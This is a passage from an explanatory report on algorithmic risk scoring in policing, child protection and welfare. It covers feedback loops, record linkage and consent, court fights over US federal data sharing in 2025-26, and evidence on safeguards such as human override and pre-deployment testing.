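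Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues that scattered crimes at random across a map. Clear hotspots appeared within 48 days, but only when patrols fed back into PredPol.

Forecasts that rely on residents' reports can still be biased. In another simulation, Akpinar and colleagues generated crimes across Bogotá and then deleted some to match how often victims in each district report crime. The software predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims rarely report crime. Those districts would get less protection than they need, even though patrols had not distorted the data.

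### How often did the forecasts come true?

The Markup checked the forecasts that PredPol, by then called Geolitica, had made for Plainfield between February and December 2018. Police had visited only 129 of the 23,760 boxes. The Markup dropped those 129, because a patrol might have prevented the crime, and counted a forecast as correct if a crime of the right type occurred in the box during the right shift.

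| Crime | Forecasts | Crimes reported | Forecasts that came true | Crimes inside a matching box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | About 5,700 | 139 | 0.6% | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | About 10,100 | 116 | 0.1% | 8 (7%) |

The Markup concluded that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The low success rates are partly unavoidable, because there were far more forecasts than crimes. Even if every robbery and assault had fallen in exactly one box, only 2.4 percent of the forecasts would have come true. The share of crimes that fell inside the boxes is a fairer test. The robbery and assault boxes covered roughly 2 percent of Plainfield's six or so square miles at any one time but contained 14 percent of the crimes, about seven times as many as randomly placed boxes would. The burglary boxes did about twice as well as chance. But officers don't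 place patrols at random, so the software would be worth buying only if it predicted crime better than they already can from knowing their streets.

Other published figures are hard to compare. A University of Chicago team led by Ishanu Chattopadhyay reported forecasting crime a week ahead with roughly 90 percent accuracy, according to the Los Angeles Times. That figure is an AUC, which can be high even if few forecasts come true. *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, cites a Dutch pilot in which over 30 percent of thefts happened in the predicted zones. That would be impressive if the zones covered 3 percent of the city, but about what chance would produce if they covered 30 percent.

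Plainfield also shows that a forecast cannot start a feedback loop if nobody acts on it. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), a police captain there told The Markup that he doubted his officers had used the software much, if at all. In 11 departments that shared arrest data, arrests in the forecast areas were about as common on days without a forecast as on days with one. Across 38 jurisdictions, the software still disproportionately picked neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole.

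### One family, two reports

Child protection has a similar feedback loop because an agency's past decisions supply both the predictors and the outcome being predicted. A county using the earlier invented formula, which gives one point for each month a parent spent in jail last year and two for each previous report, might investigate every family with 8 points or more.

A father has spent four months in jail, and the family has one earlier report, so its score is 6. In March a teacher calls because the daughter has no winter coat. The screener sees the score and closes the report without an investigation. In June a neighbour calls about shouting. The March call now counts as an earlier report, which raises the score to 8, so the county investigates. A call that nobody looked into can therefore lead to a later investigation, even if nothing at home has changed.

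The investigation creates more records. An investigator may notice drinking or an overcrowded flat that would go unrecorded in a family that wasn't investigated. If a court later removes the daughter, the case counts as a correct prediction in the next version's training data and strengthens the weight on jail time and earlier reports. If the neighbour had not called, the family would not be in that data, because the Allegheny builders trained their model only on investigated reports.

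Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring and parole have the same problem, since an employer learns only how the people it hired perform. The more closely a county follows its scores, the less it learns about low-scoring families. At the investigation rates under the later Allegheny tool, a future model would learn from about 820 of every 1,000 reports in the highest-risk group and 190 of every 1,000 in the lowest. If the scores were too low for some kind of family, few cases would reveal it.

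Some of what investigators record is opinion. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared risk forms completed by caseworkers in Washington State with their written notes on the same families. A poor rating for the parent's "cooperation with agency" was one of the strongest predictors of a high overall risk rating. It was also associated with poor ratings for parenting skills and affection. A mother who resents the visit may therefore look more dangerous in the data, and newer algorithms use such forms. In 31.5 percent of the cases whose notes described an unsafe home, the form did not record that risk.

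A feedback loop can also run the other way, when acting on a prediction prevents the outcome. Police in England and Wales predict which domestic abuse cases will turn serious. In *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) had to correct for the possibility that an officer's prediction may change what happens next. If police protect a woman because they rate her case high-risk and her partner does not attack again, the rating looks like a mistake. In child protection, a family that gets help and keeps its children enters the training data as low-risk, so the next model may wrongly score similar families as safe without help.

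It is unknown which effect is stronger in child protection. Scores led to more foster care placements in the Northampton trial, but the Allegheny evaluations and the Colorado trial did not measure how much an investigation raises a family's later scores. Teachers and neighbours cannot see the scores, so their calls should weaken the loop in the same way as residents' crime reports, although callers have their own biases.

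Warnings about racial bias in this field tend to go beyond the evidence. *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (2023) argues that predictive models could start a "cycle of bias" against Māori families. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (2022) notes that racial and economic disparities often grow the further children go into the system. A feedback loop could produce that pattern, but so could separate biased decisions by officials at each stage, or differences in families' circumstances.

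### From one agency's records to another's

When agencies link their files, a disparity in policing can spread to agencies that don't make arrests. Suppose that two neighbourhoods each have 100 parents who use drugs. Police arrest 20 of them in one neighbourhood and 5 in the other, and each arrested parent spends two months in jail. To a child protection agency without jail records, the two groups look the same. After linking, the invented rule above gives two points to 20 families in one neighbourhood and 5 in the other. Some of those families cross the threshold, and the agency's own files then contain a disparity that will remain even if the police change how they patrol.

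*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much unequal arrest rates distort the risk scores that judges and probation officers use as advice. The estimate uses four of these scores, including the British Offender Group Reconviction Scale, calculated for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Black people scored only 0.5 to 2.8 points higher on a scale of 100 than white people of similar age, sex and arrest history.

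Comparing people with the same number of arrests hides differences in offending if police catch some groups more often. Suppose police make an arrest for 4 percent of one group's offences and 2 percent of another's. One arrest then represents an average of 25 offences in the first group and 50 in the second.

Zilka and colleagues estimated arrest rates from national surveys of drug use and crime victims, and used those rates to add the missing offences to people's records. When they compared Black and white people with similar offences instead of similar arrests, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. The scores and arrests are real, but the missing offences are simulated. The surveys are national, so arrest rates in Harris County may differ, and the researchers had to assume who committed the missing offences.

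The Chicago team found more direct evidence of unequal enforcement in arrest records. When crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests there rose and arrests in poor areas fell, as if police had shifted their attention. When crime rose in poor areas, arrests did not always rise.

A county's ability to correct for such gaps depends on how it uses the records. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) distinguishes errors in a predictor from errors in a target. If arrests are only a predictor and the target is accurate, a model with data on group membership can learn that an arrest is weaker evidence for a heavily policed group. It can't learn this if arrests are also the target, because it has no accurate outcome to learn from. A child protection tool uses jail records as predictors, so adjusting for heavy policing might work, but the tool's target is removal, which has biases of its own.

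In the ACLU's audit of the Allegheny tool, the "ever" predictors accounted for only about a tenth of the gap in recommended investigations between Black and other households, among reports naming five or more people. Justice records may account for more of the gap than this, because the model still included months in jail, or less, because some of the "ever" predictors concern other services.

A small imported gap between groups can have a large effect when an agency helps or investigates only a few people. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) shows that the ratio between two groups' chances of selection grows roughly exponentially as places become scarcer, the ranking becomes more precise and the gap between the groups' average scores widens. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same shape, but one group's average is half a standard deviation higher. If the agency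 selects half of everyone, people in the higher group are 1.5 times as likely to be chosen. If it selects about 1.5 percent, they are 3.7 times as likely. At that lower selection rate, a noisier score that halves the difference between the averages reduces the ratio to 1.9.

Moon and colleagues tested the idea on 583 families from a Toronto child welfare agency, comparing the inner city with the outer districts. AI software scored the families from their case notes, and the researchers added random noise to imitate a less precise tool. The gap between the two areas widened as the scores became more precise and service places became fewer. Nobody allocated services this way, so the result describes the scores, not what happened to families. A wider gap is not always unfair, since one group may need more help. But if the difference in average scores comes from police patrols, a more precise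 model reproduces that difference more faithfully.

### Which links have researchers measured?

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Officers follow the forecasts | Los Angeles officers patrolled the boxes, while Plainfield's hardly did | Measured, and varies by department |
| Patrols add records | Arrests doubled in the algorithm's boxes, roughly in line with crime there | Partly measured |
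| New records change later patrols | The urn model and the Oakland and Baltimore simulations | Modelled only |
| Scores change foster care decisions | The Northampton trial | Measured in one county |
| An investigation raises later scores | Follows from using earlier reports as predictors | Size not measured |
| Arrest gaps enter risk scores | Zilka and colleagues, with simulated hidden offences | Partly modelled |
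| Linked records widen gaps in child protection scores | The ACLU's audit of past reports | Measured on past data, not live decisions |

These studies have field evidence for each step of the policing loop except the last, in which new records influence later patrols. To measure that effect, a city could randomly assign whole districts to software-directed or ordinary patrols for several years, keep each district's records separate, and survey residents to count crime. The Los Angeles trial assigned days instead of districts and counted crime from police files.

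## Did people agree, and how do records come to serve new purposes?

Agencies seldom ask people before linking their records. Michigan compared its whole benefit roll with police warrants without anyone's permission, and the Allegheny tool scores every family that somebody reports.

Consent means something only if a person can refuse. A mother who needs food benefits will sign whatever comes with the application, so her signature is little evidence of what she accepts. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is usually not a valid basis for using personal data when one side has far more power than the other, and public authorities are the main example in the regulation's preamble. Asking for consent later is also difficult because many records are old. Allegheny County's data warehouse opened in 2001, and staff would have to trace decades of former clients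 to ask about uses that did not exist when those clients gave their details.

A system that lets people leave may also lose the people it most wants to find. In Allegheny County, courts remove about 18 of every 1,000 children from home before their third birthday. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 families refuse to let the county use their records. If they are a random 50, the county loses sight of about one of the 18 children. If parents who have had trouble with the agency refuse more often, the same 50 could include the families of six. The county would see a 5 percent refusal rate either way. (The refusals are invented.)

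Consent does protect some records. Since the 1970s, American federal law has generally required drug treatment programmes to get a patient's written agreement before disclosing records. Congress feared that people would avoid treatment if the police could learn about it.

### An opt-out in Pittsburgh, silence in New York

An opt-out is practical for Hello Baby, Allegheny County's programme for parents of newborns, because its score affects only offers of voluntary help, so a family that opts out bears most of the consequences itself. If families could opt out of the tool that screens abuse reports, a child who had no say in the decision might be harmed.

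An opt-out is still much weaker than agreement, because the county treats silence as permission and a parent who has just given birth may not read a leaflet about data.

New York City's child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, does not offer that choice. Its model estimates the chance that a child in a family it is dealing with will suffer serious physical or sexual abuse in the next 18 months. The model is advisory, and senior staff give cases with high scores extra review. The Markup reported in 2025 that the model used 279 predictors, including the family's neighbourhood and the mother's age, and that families and their lawyers were not told about the scores. The city lists the model in its public inventory of algorithms, but a parent would have to know to look there, and the entry would not show her score.

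The agency can reasonably argue that the score mainly prompts supervisors to check caseworkers' work, which protects children without accusing anybody. But extra review can lead to more visits and questions. If a false match raises a family's score, the parents cannot point out the error because they don't know that a score exists.

### What the law puts in place of consent

European and British law lets a public body use personal data without consent if a law obliges it to, or if it needs the data for a public task that the law gives it. A benefit office that must check claimants' earnings relies on legal obligation. A council that assesses children in need usually relies on public task.

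Purpose limitation then restricts what else the body may do with the records. Under the GDPR, an agency that wants to reuse data has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, how the person gave the data, how sensitive they are, how the reuse could affect the person and what safeguards exist. If a housing office collected tenants' incomes to set their rents, it could probably reuse them to identify tenants who qualify for a further discount, but probably not to choose whose homes the police should visit.

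A national law could still authorise the police use, even if that use is incompatible with the original purpose, provided the law is a necessary and proportionate way to prevent crime, protect public security or pursue certain other public aims. SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, operated under such a law until a court struck it down.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate exemption for crime and tax. It lifts purpose limitation only as far as the rule would hinder that work, so the police can more easily justify asking for one suspect's address than for every claimant's. In 2025 Parliament listed reuses that count as compatible without the usual assessment, including detecting crime and safeguarding children. This gives schools and clinics one less reason to hesitate before sharing records, but it also means that nobody has to ask whether the new use is fair.

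The main American federal law, the Privacy Act of 1974, prohibits an agency from disclosing a person's record without written permission unless one of a dozen exceptions applies. The broadest exception is "routine use", a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency writes its own list of routine uses, publishes it in the *Federal Register* and takes comments for 30 days. A single notice can therefore allow an agency to disclose records on millions of people, few of whom will ever see the notice.

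Courts have put some limits on using records for new purposes. In 1989, a federal appeals court considered a case in which naval investigators had given a reservist's criminal investigation file to his civilian employer, the immigration service. The judges ruled that the reason for disclosing a record must be concretely related to the reason for collecting it, and that the employer's possible interest in the file was not enough.

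Another exception allows disclosure for law enforcement with only a written request from the head of the agency that wants the record. The act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents. It mostly regulates federal agencies, so a county's data warehouse is largely outside it.

### How a system's purpose changes

Function creep occurs when data or a system intended for one purpose comes to serve another without a fresh decision that this is acceptable. The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". "Imperceptibly" is the key word. Systems are often put to new uses, and many of these are welcome. Koops objects when a change alters what a system fundamentally does but officials treat it as a minor extension that needs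 no debate.

The American government created the Social Security number in 1936 to record workers' earnings. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt told federal agencies to use it whenever they needed a new numbering system for people, and in the early 1960s the tax authority adopted it. For a quarter of a century the cards carried the words "not for identification". By 2013 Michigan's computer was using the number to match people on food assistance with arrest warrants.

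Records usually come to serve new purposes in steps, as happened with Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. It opened in 2003 to determine which country should handle an asylum claim. From 2015, national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, could also search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. Under rules that took effect in June 2026, governments take fingerprints and facial images from children as young as 6, down from 14, and use the database to track irregular migration more generally. As a result, a fingerprint that once helped determine where a family's claim would be heard can now make someone a suspect or help a government deport them.

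European lawmakers voted on each of these extensions, so Koops's definition fits Eurodac only in part. Critics who call it function creep mean that the extensions together changed Eurodac much more than lawmakers acknowledged in any single vote.

### The American drive to join federal records

On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". It directed agency heads to share unclassified records with one another and to secure "unfettered access to comprehensive data" from every state programme that receives federal money. Its stated purpose was to find fraud. Separately, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team Trump had set up, sought data held by the Social Security Administration, the Treasury and the Department of Education. Those efforts also led to lawsuits, according to Bloomberg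 Law's *States Win Order Blocking USDA Demand for SNAP Recipients' Data* (2025).

The largest disputes concern food assistance, Medicaid and tax records. In each, the federal government wanted records that people had supplied to get a benefit or obey the law, and courts had to decide who else could use them.

In May 2025 the Department of Agriculture told the states to give it the names, birth dates, addresses, Social Security numbers and benefit payments of everyone who had applied for or received food assistance since January 2020. The department had previously reviewed only samples. When 21 states and the District of Columbia sued, it threatened to withhold money, including up to $338 million a quarter from California.

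Judge Maxine Chesney blocked the threat in October 2025, and in February 2026 she blocked a second demand that also covered citizenship, income and assets. She explained her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion to Enforce* (2026). The food assistance statute lets states disclose applicants' information only to people who administer or enforce assistance programmes, and only for that work, but the department's public notice had announced wider uses. The statute also allows access only under security rules that both sides accept, although a state may not refuse reasonable ones.

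Chesney rejected some of the states' arguments. She agreed that the department was entitled to possess the records, not merely inspect them, and that it had explained why it wanted a complete set instead of samples the states had picked. She rejected the claim that the 1988 matching act applied. The department admitted that it planned to compare the records with other federal data, but it would first use them to build a new database. She concluded that the act applies only later, when the department runs the comparison with another agency. Neither she nor the parties could find an earlier ruling on this question. On this reading, a federal agency can collect records on millions of people before any of the act's requirements take effect.

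The injunction helps only people in the states that sued. Most states, including Nevada, one of the plaintiffs, gave the department what it asked for, according to an Associated Press report in the Butler Eagle. The lawsuit was still open in September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture*. The Clearinghouse also reports the states' claim that the department removed from its website a promise that applicants' information would not be used to enforce immigration law.

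Since at least 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had followed a policy of not using Medicaid data to arrest and deport people. People who enrolled had been told so explicitly, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington. In June 2025 the agency that runs Medicaid began giving ICE its data anyway, and it appeared to have opened all its information on all patients, including citizens. Foreign nationals who are in the country unlawfully cannot enrol in full Medicaid, but the programme pays hospitals for their emergency care, which is one way their addresses reach the files.

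In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stopped this in 20 states (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). Several statutes seemed to let immigration officials have the data, so he did not rule out sharing it altogether. He objected that the agencies had reversed a promise that patients, hospitals and states relied on, without explaining why or considering a narrower transfer. Koops objects to function creep for much the same reason, that nobody acknowledges how big the change is.

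The agencies then published their reasons, and Chhabria accepted most of them in December 2025 in a second order of the same title, covering 22 states. An immigration statute requires federal agencies to provide information about the identity and location of foreign nationals when the government asks for it. The Privacy Act's exception for law enforcement would also allow the disclosure. ICE argued that these people are typically obliged to give the government their addresses already, so their wish for secrecy deserved little weight. Chhabria called the documents "hardly masterpieces" but found that they met the law's undemanding standard. ICE could receive the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, birth date and Medicaid number of people unlawfully in the country. If the agencies could not separate those details from other patients' data, they could share nothing.

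The agencies soon broke these limits. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reported that on 7 January 2026 Medicaid officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many in the country legally. A second file, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens. Chhabria paused all sharing for immigration enforcement in late May. Officials later admitted that they had sent the January file again by mistake, while trying to send data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the new copy, searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the old one. ICE had also passed the file to Palantir, whose ELITE app shows agents the addresses of people they may deport. ICE staff asked the company in a chat message to delete the file, and Palantir said it had done so, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026).

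The app is advisory because an agent still decides whom to arrest. But a limit on reuse is difficult to enforce after a transfer. In this case, an ICE official told the court that the agency could not be sure it had found every version of the file.

On 3 September 2026, Chhabria ruled that ICE cannot have data on people with valid, unexpired visas. He also told both sides to agree on how to protect others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

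Immigrants who work without permission often pay income tax, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long encouraged them to file. After officials misused tax records in the Watergate era, Congress barred the IRS from sharing them except under strict conditions. One exception allows the IRS to give investigators a taxpayer's address for a criminal case unrelated to tax. In 2025 ICE asked for the latest addresses of up to 1.28 million people.

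The law requires the requesting agency to supply an address for each person. The IRS accepted any request with a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, whether or not it was a real postal code. This matters for record linkage as well as privacy, because a real address helps distinguish two people with the same name. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the IRS had passed on 47,289 records by the time a judge stopped it, and that a federal appeals court upheld the block on 8 September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure released records without any individual review, so disclosure was automatic even if people later decided whom to arrest.

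| Records | Limit on reuse before 2025 | Ground that the government claimed | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance | Statute: only for running assistance programmes | Power to inspect and audit state records | Blocked in the states that sued, but most states complied |
| Medicaid | Mainly the agencies' own policies | Immigration statutes and the Privacy Act's exception for law enforcement | Basic details allowed on people unlawfully present, after a pause; exact scope disputed |
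| Tax | Statute: strict conditions for each disclosure | Exception for criminal investigations | Blocked, after the IRS had passed on 47,289 records |

Courts gave the firmest protection where Congress had written a specific limit into law. Medicaid patients mostly had a promise from the health agency, and Chhabria doubted in August 2025 whether the agency could have kept it if the immigration authorities had insisted. Allegheny County's promise never to use Hello Baby's scores in child protection decisions is also a policy, which a future administration could drop. These comparisons are limited because all three sets of rulings came early in their cases and depended on different statutes.

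Trump gave fraud as the reason for ending "silos", but the most extensive sharing served deportation, and the effort later extended to voters. In October 2026 a federal judge declared that a project to send sensitive information on millions of voters to the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, was illegal, according to News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026).

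### What parents accept

Rosalind Edwards, Val Gillies and Sarah Gorin surveyed British parents about linking family records to decide which families need help, and found that support varied widely. It was higher among parents who were white, better educated and better off. Black parents, lone parents and parents with larger families trusted the practice less. Public agencies also tend to know more about these groups, so majority support can conceal opposition among the families most likely to be flagged.

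American research has found similar distrust, in much smaller groups. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Anna Brown, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with parents, caseworkers and service providers. Participants' discomfort with scoring came largely from their distrust of the child welfare system itself. Several of the researchers had worked on such tools, including two who helped build Allegheny's, which makes the unfavourable finding more credible. In a 2022 study, Logan Stapleton and colleagues ran seven workshops with 35 people, including affected parents and staff. Many wanted the data used to identify where the agency was failing families, instead of predicting which families might fail.

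People who volunteer for workshops often have strong views, so these studies can show why some parents object but not how many do. They suggest that a clearer leaflet would not persuade parents whose complaint is about the agency.

### Do people stay away?

If people avoid clinics or schools because they fear where their details will go, linking records can harm the people it is supposed to help and make the records worse. In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), the sociologist Sarah Brayne looked for such avoidance in two large American surveys. People whom the police had stopped, arrested or jailed were less likely than similar people to see a doctor when they needed one, hold a bank account, or be in school or formal work. They were no less likely to volunteer or attend religious services, which involve few formal records. This makes it harder to attribute the result to more disorganised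 lives, though it does not rule that out.

Mothers who fear child protection seem to keep using services but hide some of their problems. Kelley Fong interviewed 83 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island, for *Concealment and Constraint* (2019). Few avoided services altogether, because they needed them and because a missed medical appointment can itself look like neglect. But a mother might take her child to every check-up and never mention that the electricity was off or that she was depressed. The clinic then cannot help with either problem, and a model that uses its records gives a lower risk score to the mothers who conceal most.

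The best evidence on linked records comes from Secure Communities, a federal programme that began in 2008. It automatically sent fingerprints taken at local jails to the immigration authorities as well as the FBI. The programme reached counties at different times, so the economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang could compare counties before and after it arrived. In *Fear and the Safety Net*, they found that Hispanic households headed by citizens became less likely, relative to other households, to claim food assistance or sign up for subsidised health insurance. Citizens cannot be deported, so they were probably afraid for relatives. The study measures the combined effect of the data link and the additional deportations it enabled, so it cannot show the effect of data sharing alone.

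Opponents of the Medicaid transfer predict the same response. The National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, argued in a court brief (NHeLP (2025)) that the policy was already deterring people from care, including citizens born in the United States. Chhabria accepted the states' evidence that it threatened to disrupt Medicaid significantly. But that finding does not establish how many appointments people missed, and enrolment also changes with wages, eligibility rules and visible arrests. The earlier research makes some loss of care likely but does not show how large it is.

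### When agencies fail to share

Refusing to link records can also lead to deaths. In August 2002 Ian Huntley, a school caretaker in Soham, England, murdered two ten-year-old girls, Holly Wells and Jessica Chapman. In the 1990s Humberside Police had dealt with a series of allegations that he had committed sexual offences, and social services knew about several of them. None led to a conviction. When he applied for the school job, the check on him found nothing. The force at first blamed data protection law for the missing records. Sir Michael Bichard's official inquiry rejected that explanation in 2004 and found serious failings in how the force kept and shared its intelligence.

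The case complicates the argument against using unproven allegations, because several separate complaints of the same kind against one man were a good reason to keep him out of a school.

In a simpler American failure, the US Air Force never told the FBI that it had convicted Devin Kelley in 2012 of assaulting his wife and stepson. The conviction should have barred him from buying a gun, but he passed the background checks, bought rifles and in November 2017 killed 26 people, counting an unborn child, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. A federal judge later held the government 60 percent responsible.

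Inquiries like Bichard's begin with a death and work back to the record that might have prevented it. They do not count the people with similar records who never hurt anyone, so they tend to overstate how clear the warning was. In both cases, one known record had to reach one official making one lawful check, which takes much less than a data warehouse. A statute can require such a transfer without opening the whole file to anyone else.

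Record transfers are harder to specify in advance for child protection, because nobody knows beforehand which agency holds the important detail. A county that permits only the transfers it has specified will sometimes miss a child whose warning signs are spread across several agencies' files.

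## Which safeguards have been shown to work?

Most of the systems described so far had safeguards, even if the only one was an official who could overrule the computer. Agencies adopt safeguards far more often than they test them. In the table, "field" means that researchers observed whether a safeguard worked on live cases, and "past data" means that they tested it by rerunning old cases. "Only recommended" means that nobody has measured the safeguard's effect, even if agencies already use it.

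| Safeguard | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can overrule the score | Field | They catch some wrong scores and ignore some useful ones |
| Trial run before adoption | Field | Exposed faults that tests on past cases had missed |
| Correcting bias in the training data | Field | Worked on past cases, failed on live ones |
| Fewer data sources | Past data | Little accuracy lost |
| Expiry of old records | Past data | Little accuracy lost, racial gap slightly smaller |
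| Checks against outcomes the agency does not control | Past data | Partly supported one tool |
| Hiding the score from later decision makers | Only recommended | Indirect evidence that scores sway them |
| Notice and appeal | Only recommended | Court cases show what bad notice does |
| Outside audit | Only recommended | Audits find faults, but their effect is unmeasured |
| Monitoring for faults | Only recommended | One known fault shows the need |

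### Staff who can overrule the score

A software error in Allegheny County let researchers test human review. After launching its screening tool in August 2016, the county found that some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong. The program that retrieved a family's history sometimes returned a zero where the records held a positive number, so a family with several earlier cases could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores staff saw up to December 2017 with scores recalculated from corrected inputs. Most were identical or close, but some differed widely.

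Version 1 labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" when a child's score for removal reached 18, but a supervisor could still close the report. Staff investigated 66 percent of the reports with this label, and 57 percent of those that had it only because of the fault.

Staff did better when the fault made a score too low. Among families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Later decisions suggest that staff were right to worry about families whose scores were too low. Of those they investigated in the 11 to 15 range, the agency opened a case for more than half, compared with 15 percent of the other families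 investigated in that range.

These were real calls, which makes the result more convincing than a laboratory exercise, but the error was easy to catch because the screeners could read the family's true history on another screen. A false match puts a stranger's jail booking in both the score and the history, so the screener has nothing to check the score against. Staff were also much worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as correctly scored ones, and they still investigated more than half of the families wrongly given the mandatory label.

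Some of the screeners' apparent insight may be an artefact of the recalculation, which used later records. Staff had sometimes changed who was listed as the perpetrator in those records, so the "correct" score could reflect a fact that a screener had learned on the phone. These screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and nobody has tested whether people trained with a score on the screen would notice as much.

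Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which child welfare teams discussed 207 reports. For a random subset of reports, the team could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 after discussing the report. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but gave little weight to the rest. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described middling scores as useless.

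Nobody questioned a score that agreed with the team's view, and workers usually explained away one that didn't. One worker guessed that a report would score 8, learned that it had scored 15, and decided to "stick with 8". Eiermann and colleagues found two reports, scored 16 and 20, in which the high score changed the decision. The team had planned to close both reports but reconsidered.

Some of the workers' objections were sound. The tool did not use the current allegation, so a child with a new injury and no history could score very low. Other objections were guesses. Workers assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

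Across all the reports, the score had no detectable relationship with the decision, but the estimate is imprecise. Given the published standard error, a family that scored 10 points higher than another could have had about 80 percent higher odds of being investigated, or less than half the odds. The study also covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them.

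Human review in Douglas County therefore protected families from bad scores mostly by neutralising all scores, including good ones. It did not protect them when a wrong score matched a wrong first impression. The trial elsewhere in Colorado found that a team can still gain from a score it is free to ignore, so the freedom to overrule scores is not itself the problem.

Allegheny makes it harder for staff to override flags. Up to December 2017, under Version 1, staff closed about a third of the reports labelled mandatory. With the later version, they closed fewer than one in five of the reports that met the high-risk criteria. A rule change probably explains part of the drop, because the later protocol excludes households whose children are all in their late teens, and many of the overrides had involved older children. The rest could be because the flags improved or because supervisors stopped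 resisting them. Supervisors must record why they override a flag, so the county could find out which, but no published evaluation has used those reasons to check whether the overrides were right.

### The English models that never went live

An agency can also test a model before anyone relies on it. The research centre What Works for Children's Social Care did this with four English councils and published the results in September 2020. The researchers built 24 models to predict eight outcomes chosen by council staff, such as whether a child whose case had been closed would return within a year and need a formal protection plan. They used three to seven years of records and tested each model on cases that were not in its training data but whose outcomes were already known, and no social worker used the predictions.

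Before they began, the researchers set a standard of 0.65 for average precision, which suits rare outcomes better than AUC does. Average precision is calculated by ranking the children from highest score to lowest. For each child who had the outcome, it takes the share of children with the outcome from the top of the list down to and including that child, then averages those shares. In the invented example of eight families earlier, the removals ranked first, third and sixth, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) ÷ 3, or 0.72. If the same formula ranks 1,000 families of whom only 30 have a removal, the AUC stays at 73 percent but the average precision falls to about 0.37, because the list contains so many more families without a removal.

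*Machine learning in children's services* (CYP Now, 2021) reports that none of the 24 models reached 0.65. Ten exceeded 65 percent on a different measure, AUC, but the researchers considered this easy to achieve because it mostly reflects the many children who were never at risk. Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children who went on to have the outcome, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. If 50 of 1,000 children are at risk, a model with these error rates would flag 25 children, 10 of them at risk, and miss the other 40 at-risk children.

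The models still had some predictive value. In that example, a flagged child is eight times as likely to be at risk as a child picked at random. A 0.65 threshold is demanding when most of the outcomes affect between 2 and 7 percent of children, because random guessing would score between 0.02 and 0.07. The 40 missed children were a stronger reason to stop, since a social worker who trusts the model may worry less about children it does not flag.

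The Allegheny tool caught more than half of later removals, a better result than the English models achieved, but the outcome was easier to find in its test. Removal followed about a fifth of the Allegheny reports, making the outcome several times as common as in the English tests.

Adding text from social workers' reports improved some of the models' predictions and worsened others. Michael Sanders, who ran the centre, had found a large benefit from text in an earlier study of one borough. He suspected that text goes out of date quickly as staff and working methods change. In a poll of 129 social workers, no use of prediction had more than 26 percent support, and 34 percent thought nobody should use it at all. Hackney council in London had already dropped a commercial profiling system in late 2019 because it had not delivered the expected benefits.

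The most useful safeguard in the English study was probably that the researchers set the standard before they saw the results. Otherwise, someone could have picked out the ten respectable AUCs and called the project a success.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further and ran its model, Smart Check, on real welfare applicants. The model was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which applications go to investigators. Its score did not reject anybody, but flagged applicants could be told to provide bank statements, summoned to city hall or visited at home unannounced. The city found nothing wrong in more than half of such investigations.

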